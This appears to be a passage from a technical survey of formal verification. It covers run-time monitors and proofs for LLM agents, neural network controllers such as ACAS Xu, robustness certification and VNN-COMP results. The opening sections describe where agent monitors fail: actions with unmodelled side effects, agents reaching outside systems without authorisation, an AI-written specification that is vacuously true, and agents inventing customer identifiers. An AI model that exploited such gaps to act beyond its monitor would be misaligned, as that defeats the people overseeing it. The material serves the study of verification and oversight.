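The theorem is about events in the model, so it applies to a real agent only if every action the agent can take on the outside world goes through the framework's interface and appears in the model as a boundary event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. A proof about the framework cannot establish it, because it depends on how people have installed and configured the system. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation, which shows why each deployment needs separate evidence for the assumption.

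Schneider pointed out that a rule against sending messages works only if the designers have identified every way the system can send one. More recent proofs about agents have the same limitation. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction that every reachable state is safe, assuming that the monitor controls every action and that actions have no side effects outside the model. The Lean proofs in *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, also do not cover hidden effects or whether the agent's tools are described accurately.

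The records that a rule relies on must also be correct. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof that an agent can use an authorisation only once. The proof assumes that the issuer of authorisations is honest, and it does not show that an approval service keeps its records correctly. In the bill-paying example, an entry wrongly marked "approved" would allow the agent to follow the rule and still make a payment that nobody had approved.

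A narrow interface makes effect exclusivity easier to check and the theorem more informative. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", a rule that allows it places almost no limit on what the agent can do. However, agents that write software usually need to run commands. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) deals with this by observing what each command does before its effects become permanent. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the computer's files, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It translates these records into simpler actions, such as "copy" and "upload", which a monitor written in Lean checks against a policy. If the policy permits them, the system saves the changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

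The monitor keeps a confidentiality label for every file. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, then copies a confidential inventory into the same file. The file becomes confidential, so the monitor blocks a second, identical upload command. When a program reads one file and then writes another, the system treats the second file as possibly containing information from the first, even if it doesn't. The monitor therefore enforces a stricter rule than exact secrecy, as Schneider's result requires. Users can also prove that their policy preserves an invariant over runs of any length, for example that the agent never holds data labelled "secret".

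In tests on two sets of programming tasks, Sistla and colleagues report that the system blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of harmless runs on one set and 5.0 per cent on the other. Attacks that broke no rule about files, networks or privileges were out of scope. So were attacks that involved activity the system could not trace, although it can detect and block such activity as a whole. The translation from operating-system requests to simpler actions remains in the trusted base. The researchers tested it on randomly generated file operations with known correct results, but did not prove it correct.

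Moon and Varshney recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox, which restricts what the whole program can do to the computer. Ordinary sandboxes are not formally verified. A verified kernel such as seL4 could provide a proof for part of this confinement, but someone would still have to check that its assumptions are compatible with those of the framework's proof.

### A specification that constrains nothing

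Moon and Varshney used AI models to write most of the specification and proof for PocketFlow. They worried that a model that could see the program's code might write a specification that merely described what the program already did. They therefore gave the step that produced the safety rule only a description of the interface and a general template for the rules. A later step could see the code but could not weaken the rule.

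Every specification then had to pass three checks before the final verification:

- It had to be valid Dafny.
- When the system stripped the invariant down to almost nothing and emptied the supporting proofs, Dafny had to reject the result.
- When an AI model introduced a plausible error into the proof file, Dafny had to reject that too.

The procedure was tried twice on each of two agents, once with access to the code during the first step and once without. All four runs passed the three checks and the final verification, but one of the resulting specifications had a serious gap.

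The agent looked up documents and was supposed to read only those on an approved list. The template had a list of tool calls and a rule that every call on it must use an approved tool, but it had no place for documents. The AI model treated reading a document as a kind of tool call when it had no access to the code, so the rule still restricted which documents the agent could read. With access to the code, the model distinguished documents from tools and left the list of tool calls empty in every state. A rule about every item on an empty list is always true, so this one would have held even for an agent that could read any document.

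The equivalent mistake for the bill-paying agent would be to prove that every payment on a list has an approval, using a model that never adds payments to the list. This is harder to notice than the CompCert theorems that had turned into "True", because the rule looks correct and the fault is in the model of the agent's steps.

The three checks missed the gap because they tested whether damaging the main proof would make it fail, not whether each rule ever applied to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that the list in each rule is non-empty in some reachable state. For the bill-paying agent, one run in which an approved payment goes through would be enough. This check would catch an empty rule, but not a rule that applies to real events and still leaves out something people care about.

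### Translating rules and finishing tasks

Most organisations write their rules in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into logic before a monitor can enforce them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for agents, and identifies this translation as the main bottleneck.

On one benchmark, the language model GPT-4o's translations of planning problem descriptions into a formal planning language were grammatically valid 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 per cent. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2 per cent. For translations into linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, the review reports figures from 44.4 to 86.11 per cent, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. GPT-4o dates from 2024,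 so these figures may underestimate current models.

A small error in translating a rule into a formula can change what the rule permits. "No payment without approval" might become "every payment has an approval at some point in the run". That formula is grammatical, but it lets the agent pay first and get approval later. It also isn't a safety property, because approval could still come later at any point in the run, so Schneider's kind of monitor could not enforce it.

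Dantas and colleagues find that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. For rules like the one about payments, an inductive proof extends the guarantee to every run by checking each step. As with the spending limit, the proof does not show that the agent will complete any task.

Experiments suggest that enforcing rules on an agent's actions can leave many tasks unfinished. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. Their monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents safely completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks. Many of the unsafe completions involved customer identifiers that the model had made up. A rule that only requires an identifier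 is therefore too weak, and the framework needs to check the identifier against its own records.

This result comes from one study of two fairly small models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for it "Very Low", their lowest grade. They give the same grade to seven of the nine main claims in their review. The 5 per cent figure also includes tasks that the agents would have failed without a monitor, so it does not show how much of the shortfall the monitor caused.

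The monitor's effect on task completion also depends on what happens after it finds a forbidden action. The review describes Agent-C, a system that makes the language model produce a permitted action instead of just blocking the forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the task completion score rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

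## A neural network that steers an aircraft or machine

The proof about the bill-paying agent held whatever action the language model chose, because the framework could block the bad ones. When a neural network steers an aircraft and nothing checks its commands, a proof must also cover the network's output. A network is a long calculation whose constants come from training, and it contains nothing like the short invariants that a programmer can design into a kernel.

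The proof can use induction because the network runs in a feedback loop. Sensors measure the machine's state, the network computes a command, the machine moves, and the cycle repeats. To prove that the machine never leaves a set of safe states, a verifier only has to show that no single cycle takes it from a state inside the set to one outside. This requires analysing one pass through the network over the states in the set.

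### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It chooses the advisory from the position, heading and speed of another aircraft (the intruder), the aircraft's own speed, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers computed the advisories in advance and stored them in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

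Each network has 300 ReLUs, units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A proof that treated the two cases of every ReLU separately could have to check 2^300 cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that avoids most of this work. It searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily allowing some ReLUs to have outputs that don't match their weighted sums, and repairs these one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after several repairs have failed. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the chosen range.

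| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is directly ahead, in a specified range of situations, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (the lowest score wins) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
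| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in 1 network | 11 hours |

The counterexample was a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property too strict. They also warned that their program used rounded arithmetic, so its results were not fully rigorous.

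ACAS Xu is still a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 ACAS Xu problems, all about single decisions.

Proving properties of a network's individual decisions does not prove that aircraft stay apart. Suppose a network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second while an intruder approaches head-on. It never outputs "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the first property in the table, but the aircraft flies almost straight at the intruder. Katz and colleagues left the question of whether the advisories prevent collisions to future work.

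### Checking whole flights

Closed-loop verification analyses the network together with the aircraft's motion. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) did this for the full range of speeds and headings. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left finitely many inputs, so they could run the networks on each one.

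The algorithm starts from near collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other horizontally. It works backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have issued the advisory needed to reach the later state. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are still out of the system's range, about 18.5 kilometres apart, it has found a possible collision. If it runs out of earlier states first, no flight of any length ends in a near collision. The states the search never visited then form an inductive invariant, because they include every starting state and no step leads from them to a visited state.

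Bak and Tran made the problem easier by assuming perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The search still found near collisions within a minute. The original networks, without rounding, also produced near collisions from the same starting positions. In one near collision, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

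The proof did succeed when the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to the version with rounded inputs. Using the original networks, the researchers found a near collision at 964 feet per second. The aircraft started at different heights, and 1.5 million random simulations of that type of encounter found an average of only 0.07 near collisions.

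Tools have improved since then, but *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still describes scalability as the central obstacle. It reports that the best tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion found in real autonomous machines. The paper's own method, which it describes as a significant improvement, proves that a machine avoids unsafe states and reaches a goal within a fixed number of steps. A car's cruise control has to be safe however long the journey is, so it needs a proof without a time limit.

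### How one check can cover all time

Suppose the state of a machine is a single number x, such as a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and the requirement is |x| ≤ 1. At each step the new state is

x′ = 1.2x + π(x) + w,

where π(x) is the network's command and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, with |w| ≤ 0.1. Without any control, the error grows by 20 per cent at each step. The network has learned to output roughly −0.5x, and a verifier that computes bounds on the network's output has shown that |π(x) + 0.5x| ≤ 0.15 for every x between −1 and 1.

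We write π(x) = −0.5x + e, where e is the network's deviation from −0.5x. Then x′ = 0.7x + e + w, and for any x between −1 and 1,

|x′| ≤ 0.7 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.95.

A machine that starts with |x| ≤ 1 therefore always keeps |x| ≤ 1. The proof doesn't cover the network's output when |x| > 1, and doesn't need to, because the machine never reaches those values.

The calculation has to treat the network and the machine together. Taken separately, 1.2x can be as large as 1.2 and π(x) as large as 0.65, which gives a bound of 1.2 + 0.65 + 0.1 = 1.95. This bound is useless because it doesn't account for the network pushing left when the vehicle is too far right. Akinwande and colleagues preserve such relationships by combining the network and the machine in one calculation.

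If the disturbance can reach 0.2, the bound becomes 0.7 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.05 and the proof fails. The machine may be unsafe, since a deviation of 0.15 at x = 1 together with a gust of 0.2 would take it to 1.05. Or the verifier's bound on the deviation may be too loose. If a more precise analysis showed that the deviation never exceeds 0.1, the total would be exactly 1 and the proof would work again.

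*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) applies the same idea to more realistic machines. The method starts from a control envelope, which specifies the commands permitted in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying it stays safe forever. For a car following another at constant speed, the envelope always permits full braking and permits other accelerations only when the gap and speed meet certain conditions. A verifier then checks that the network's command is permitted in every state that satisfies the envelope's invariant.

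The researchers tested the method on networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend, assuming that the intruding aircraft flew level. They divided the problem into eight cases according to the previous advisory and excluded "clear of conflict" advisories. They proved two cases safe, in about 20 minutes each, and found counterexamples in the other six. In one counterexample, the network switched its advice from climb to descend and caused a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, they found counterexamples even in the two cases they had proved safe for level flight.

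### Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and supermartingales

The safe set in the lane example is an interval. For more complicated machines, engineers often describe it with a **barrier function** B, which assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every possible next state x′.

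The states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant. In the lane example, B(x) = |x| − 1 works. If the machine moves continuously instead of in steps, the third condition concerns how B changes over time. For example, it's enough for B to be falling whenever it equals 0.

A **Lyapunov function** V shows that a machine settles at a target state. V is continuous, equals 0 at the target, is positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the machine reaches the target. The full theorem also needs a condition that keeps the machine in a bounded region. V plays the same role as the remaining budget in the proof that the shopping agent eventually commits. In the lane example, with no disturbance and a network that outputs exactly −0.5x, x′ = 0.7x, so V(x) = |x| falls by 30 per cent at each step. With the disturbance and the deviation, |x′| ≤ 0.7|x| + 0.25, so |x| is certain to fall only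 while it is above about 0.83. The vehicle approaches or enters the band where |x| is at most about 0.83, but it may never reach the centre of the lane.

Every stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function, according to *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (2025). As with inductive invariants, the hard part is finding one simple enough to check.

Some disturbances are random, and a proof against the worst possible gust may be impossible or too pessimistic. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value after the next step is never higher than its present value. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use **reach-avoid supermartingales**, which show that a machine probably reaches a target without entering an unsafe state. Such a function V must satisfy four conditions, for some λ > 1 and ε > 0:

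1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state x.
3. V(x) ≥ λ for every unsafe state x.
4. In every state outside the target with V(x) ≤ λ, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε.

The machine then reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, which is 99 per cent when λ = 100. The average of V over all runs starts at 1 or less and cannot rise. If more than 1 per cent of runs reached a value of 100, they alone would push the average above 1. The steady fall by ε also prevents the machine from running for ever without reaching the target.

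Žikelić and colleagues also proved a better bound for machines that can only move a limited distance per step. Such a machine needs many steps to reach an unsafe state, and V tends to shrink during those steps. In one of their examples, the better bound raises the guarantee for λ = 100 from 99 to 99.87 per cent. With no target and ε = 0, the four conditions define a stochastic barrier function, which proves only that the machine probably stays safe.

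### Training a certificate and then checking it

Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and supermartingales are all certificates, and a second neural network can represent one. A training program samples states and adjusts this network wherever it violates a condition. A separate checker then searches all the states for violations. If it finds any, the program adds them to the training data and trains the network again. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that trains the controller and its supermartingale together, and can also search for a supermartingale for a fixed controller.

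The checker cannot test infinitely many states, but it can test a grid of them and use a limit on how fast the functions change to cover the rest. Suppose the expected fall in V changes by at most 4 for each unit of distance between states, and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point. The expected fall at any state then differs by at most 0.04 from the expected fall at the nearest grid point. If the expected fall is more than 0.04 at every grid point, this proves that V is expected to fall at every state.

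Nobody has to trust the training, just as nobody has to trust an AI system that writes a Lean proof. But if training never produces a valid certificate, we learn little about the controller, which may still be safe. Network size is also a problem. Teuber and colleagues report that, in similar settings, related work with guarantees for unlimited time had not handled networks with more than 30 units.

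### Combining certificates

Dividing a task into parts can make a proof possible when no single certificate can be found for the whole task. Žikelić and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a square of nine rooms, with random noise at each step and walls it must not touch. Their method found no guarantee for a single controller trained on the whole route. They then trained separate controllers for shorter trips between rooms and found a certified route that combined three of them.

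The certificates combine because each covers every starting point in the small area where the previous trip ends, and their probabilities multiply. For example, one trip had a guarantee of 72.3 per cent and a possible next trip had 72.2 per cent, which gives about 52 per cent for both. Ten trips with guarantees of 99 per cent each would give about 90 per cent. These are lower bounds, and the trajectories plotted for the certified route never touched a wall.

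Parts that run at the same time need a different rule, because each can disturb the others. Suppose two machines like the one in the lane example have states x and y, and the disturbance on each is 0.1 times the other's state. If |x| and |y| are both at most 1 now, each disturbance is at most 0.1 in size, so both states are at most 0.95 in size after the next step. The induction is sound because each machine's next state depends only on the other's present state. The proof still works if the factor of 0.1 is raised to 0.15, which brings the bound to exactly 1, but it fails at 0.2.

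Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, generalise this to many kinds of system. As in other compositional proofs, each component's guarantee depends on an assumption about its inputs. The components can be connected if their guarantees, together with any assumption about inputs from outside the system, imply every component's assumption. For Lyapunov functions, the rule also tracks how much the connections weaken the components' tendency to settle, and it certifies the combined system as stable only if enough of that tendency remains. Capucci and Myers provide the mathematics and leave practical tools to future work.

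### Dimension, cameras and errors in the physics

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable is divided into 20 intervals, the grid has 64 million cells for a machine with 6 variables and about 4 quadrillion for one with 12. Dividing a machine into parts helps only if the parts influence each other through a few variables.

Proving properties of perception from camera images is even harder. The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers, each with a clear physical meaning, but an image can have millions of pixel values. A proof about a network that steers by camera would need a complete description of the images that could appear at each position, in any light or weather and with any amount of dirt on the lens, and nobody has one.

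Engineers can instead assume a limit on the error in the estimated position. In the lane example, suppose the network's reading is wrong by at most 0.1. Its correction can then be wrong by a further 0.05, which raises the bound from 0.95 to exactly 1. The proof still holds if the verifier has checked the network for readings between −1.1 and 1.1. However, the limit of 0.1 becomes part of the trusted base, and the evidence for it has to come from tests.

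Small errors in the assumed dynamics can also invalidate a proof. If the true coefficient in the lane example is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the bound becomes 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 1.05, so the proof fails. A proof can cover a range of coefficients to allow for such errors, but here the range cannot extend beyond 1.25. Well-tested equations describe how aircraft move, but there is no equivalent for biology or society.

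The behaviour of other pilots is harder to predict. Bak and Tran point out that no collision-avoidance system can guarantee an aircraft's safety against a faster one that is trying to hit it, so any proof must assume something about the intruder.

### A run-time monitor with a backup controller

Safety is much easier to prove if a run-time monitor checks the network's commands, as the framework did for the bill-paying agent. A moving machine always needs some command, so when the monitor rejects the network's command, it switches to a simple backup controller. The proof then has to cover the monitor and the backup, but not the network.

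In the lane example with |w| ≤ 0.1, the monitor accepts a command u only if |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9. The disturbance adds at most 0.1, so |x′| ≤ 1. If the command fails this check, the backup controller uses u = −0.5x, for which |1.2x + u| = 0.7|x| ≤ 0.7. Induction now proves |x| ≤ 1 for any network, including one with random weights. The same method works for |w| ≤ 0.2, where the direct proof failed, if the monitor uses a limit of 0.8 instead of 0.9.

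Teuber and colleagues derive monitors of this kind automatically from the proof of a control envelope. For the car, the backup is full braking. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a modified F-16 jet fitted with control barrier functions, which limit a controller to commands that keep a machine inside a safe set.

The monitor still needs accurate measurements and a correct model of the machine. If x is 1 but the sensor reads 0.5, the backup command is only −0.25, and a gust of 0.1 takes the machine to 1.05. The monitor also needs a provably safe backup, which may be hard to find for an aircraft because it cannot stop in flight. If the monitor often overrides the network, the machine loses the benefits the network was meant to add, such as a smoother ride or fewer false alarms.

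For collision avoidance, the original table can serve as the backup. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with the tables of two simplified systems at every grid point. The best networks agreed with the tables at 97 per cent of points or more. A small extra table stores the entries where the network disagreed and overrides it there. The combination reproduces the full table exactly and, for one of the systems, is almost a thousand times smaller.

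This guarantee covers the grid points but not the states between them. It also assumes the table is correct, so any mistake in the table remains. This is a real risk, and Teuber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the original proposal for ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, was unsafe.

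## Small changes to the input of a neural network

Researchers who verify image classifiers usually prove a property called **local robustness**, which means that no small change to the pixels of a particular, correctly classified image alters the network's answer. They prove this for individual images because nobody can describe every image a camera might take. Interest in local robustness grew after researchers discovered that changes too small for people to notice could make accurate networks misclassify images.

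### What the specification covers

A classifier computes a score f_j(x) for each class j and picks the class with the highest score. The input x is a list of numbers x_i, one for each colour of each pixel. Let a be an image in class c. The network is locally robust at a, for distance ε, if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j and every x with |x_i − a_i| ≤ ε for all i.

Each image in CIFAR-10, a common test set, has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. If ε is 2/255, each number can move up or down by up to two of its 256 brightness levels. That allows up to 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits, so nobody could test them all.

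Local robustness became the standard target mainly because it is easy to state. The specification requires only a labelled image and a value for ε, not a definition of what a cat looks like, and the same formula works for any classifier.

The formula applies only to a chosen list of images, because no classifier that uses more than one label can be robust everywhere. Suppose a network labels one picture "cat" and another "dog", and we gradually fade the first into the second. The label must change at some point, and the images just before and after the change are almost identical. Researchers therefore verify specific images, usually from a test set, and proving that the network is robust for 10,000 of them does not prove that it is robust for a new image.

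The formula also leaves out some changes that matter in practice. Moving a picture one pixel to the left can change many of its numbers by far more than ε, and a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes some problems that cover other kinds of change. In one set, a camera moves by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second network generates distorted versions of an image, and the guarantee covers only the distortions that network can produce.

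A network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report **certified accuracy**, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness.

### Splitting cases and propagating bounds

Once we choose one of the two cases for every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any allowed input that fits those cases changes the label. Checking every combination of cases gives an exact answer, but the number of combinations can double with each additional ReLU.

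**Bound propagation** avoids checking the cases separately. It starts with a range for each input, computes a range for each neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score for class c is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network is robust at that image. The calculation is fast, but the ranges are often much too wide.

For example, suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, each neuron also has the range 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives the output a range of −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the neurons share an input, so it allows for the first being 1 while the second is 0.

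Such losses can multiply with depth. Suppose one layer turns a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next takes half the sum and half the difference of the results, which gives back a and b. (Adding a large constant to every value keeps the ReLUs from changing anything.) If a and b start between −1 and 1, their sum and difference range from −2 to 2, and the computed ranges for the recovered a and b are also −2 to 2. The two layers leave a and b unchanged but double the width of their computed ranges, so after ten such pairs of layers the ranges are 1,024 times as wide.

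Dividing a network into layers therefore doesn't by itself make a compositional proof practical. The two shopping agents could share a budget safely because each needed to know only the other's spending limit. Layers are harder because their neurons' values depend on one another, and a separate range for each neuron loses this information. An exact description could need as many pieces as the exact method has cases. Induction doesn't help either, because each layer has its own weights, so there is no repeated step to check once.

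### Tighter bounds and branch-and-bound

Better methods bound each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the relationships. If a ReLU's input z is certain to be positive, or certain to be negative, the linear function is exact. If z can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier can choose the α that gives the best result.

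In the example with two identical neurons and x between 0 and 1, both neurons equal x, so the difference is 0 and no precision is lost. If x lies between −1 and 1, the upper bound on each neuron is (x + 1)/2 and the lower bound, with α = ½, is x/2. The difference then lies between −½ and ½, which is tighter than the interval result but still not exact.

**Branch-and-bound** combines these bounds with case-splitting:

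1. Compute bounds for the whole problem. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input could have either sign and split the problem into its two cases.
3. Compute new bounds for each case, and keep splitting the cases that remain unproved.

The search ends when the bounds prove every case or the verifier finds a counterexample. For the two identical neurons, one split is enough. If x ≥ 0, both neurons output x, and if x ≤ 0, both output 0, so the difference is 0 either way. When a network has only a few inputs, some tools split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs.

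### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, also proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r".

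We can turn any such puzzle into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and two kinds of expression do the rest:

- **Clauses.** For the clause "p or not q or r", let t = p + (1 − q) + r. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − t) is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.
- **Fractions.** For each input x, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. This penalises inputs that are neither true nor false.

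The output is the sum of the clause expressions minus the penalties. It equals the number of clauses if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, and is lower otherwise. Suppose the network assigns the label "solved" when the output reaches the number of clauses, and "unsolved" otherwise. The point where every input is ½ is labeled "unsolved". With ε = ½, the network is locally robust at this point exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for deciding local robustness in every ReLU network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

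This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to verify. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but no known form of evidence for robustness is always short and quick to check.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces errors on the training images. Interval-bound training instead computes ranges for the scores over all changes up to ε and reduces the worst error those ranges allow. The resulting weights keep the ranges narrow, but they prevent the network from using some patterns that would have helped it classify images.

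VNN-COMP 2026 included six networks trained by a method that mixes this objective with training on deliberately altered images. One of them, trained for ε = 2/255, classified 83.54 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent. A network of the same design trained for 8/255 classified 57.19 per cent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of these images correctly.

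A wider network for 2/255 raised ordinary accuracy to 85.37 per cent, but its certified accuracy was lower, at 60.28 per cent. This doesn't show that it was less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.33 per cent of the images for the wider network, compared with 6.58 per cent for the narrower one. If all the unfinished cases were robust, the wider network would be robust on 74.6 per cent of the images and the narrower one on 72.6 per cent.

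### How well the tools performed in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. Most were about robustness, and others were about control, power grids and database software. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch-and-bound with linear bounds on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or about 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

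These are its results on some of the 2026 problem sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Simple image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
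| Image generators with five inputs | 500,000–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some problems about that network let only a single pixel change, and the image generators have only five inputs to vary. The overall share solved depends just as much on which problems people submit. The organisers of the problem set for the 100-class classifiers had removed the images that simple bound propagation could verify. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems chosen from the six specially trained networks.

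A deliberately simple tool, which searched for counterexamples and then tried bound propagation without splitting, proved 544 properties. It ran without a graphics processor, so branch-and-bound explains only part of the gap between 544 and 1,982.

Eight of the 13 tools gave wrong or unsupported answers. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, largely because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts probably miss some false proofs, because the organisers catch a false claim of robustness only if another tool proposes a counterexample that proves valid when they run the network on it. To expose more of these errors, one problem set contains counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every problem in the 2025 version had one, so any tool that claimed to prove a property there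 probably had a bug.

Rounding adds further uncertainty, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while real networks round at every step. An input very close to the boundary between two labels can therefore get different labels from different software.

Most of these results require trusting the verifier. This is more striking for Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, because its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, although it had no recorded errors. An independent checker can examine a Lean proof that an AI system wrote, but the competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that another program can check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

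### What can be certified for language models

Local robustness is hard even to specify for text, because adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it with entirely different words. One VNN-COMP problem set addresses this for sentences such as a user's question about whether a chatbot is human. Researchers generated misspelled and reworded versions of each sentence, used a language model to convert each version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gave the same label throughout the box.

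That classifier has about 4,000 parameters. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new paraphrase can fall outside the box. Another problem set uses transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, but these are image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. There appears to be no published proof that any large language model follows a rule about the content of its answers for every possible prompt.

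Weaker guarantees are available, and they differ in what they cover. **Randomised smoothing** replaces a classifier with a new one that adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common label has probability at least p, where p > ½. The new classifier then gives the same label for every input within a straight-line distance of

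R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The formula works because a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy inputs only slightly, and this limits how much the probability of any label can change.

Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it can handle much larger networks than exact methods. The guarantee covers every input within the radius, but p is estimated from random samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must run the network many times for each answer and may be less accurate than the original. For text, the noise can consist of randomly deleting or replacing words.

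*BEAVER* (2025) computes proven lower and upper bounds on the probability that a language model's reply to a given prompt satisfies a rule. The bounds start at 0 and 1 and tighten as the method explores possible replies, expanding the most probable partial replies first. Suppose the rule is that a reply must not contain a certain phone number. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a short refusal and 0.2 to replies that begin with the number, the lower bound rises to 0.7 and the upper bound falls to 0.8. The remaining 0.1 belongs to replies not yet explored. The bounds are valid whenever the method stops, but they apply only to that prompt, and the rule must be one that a program can check.

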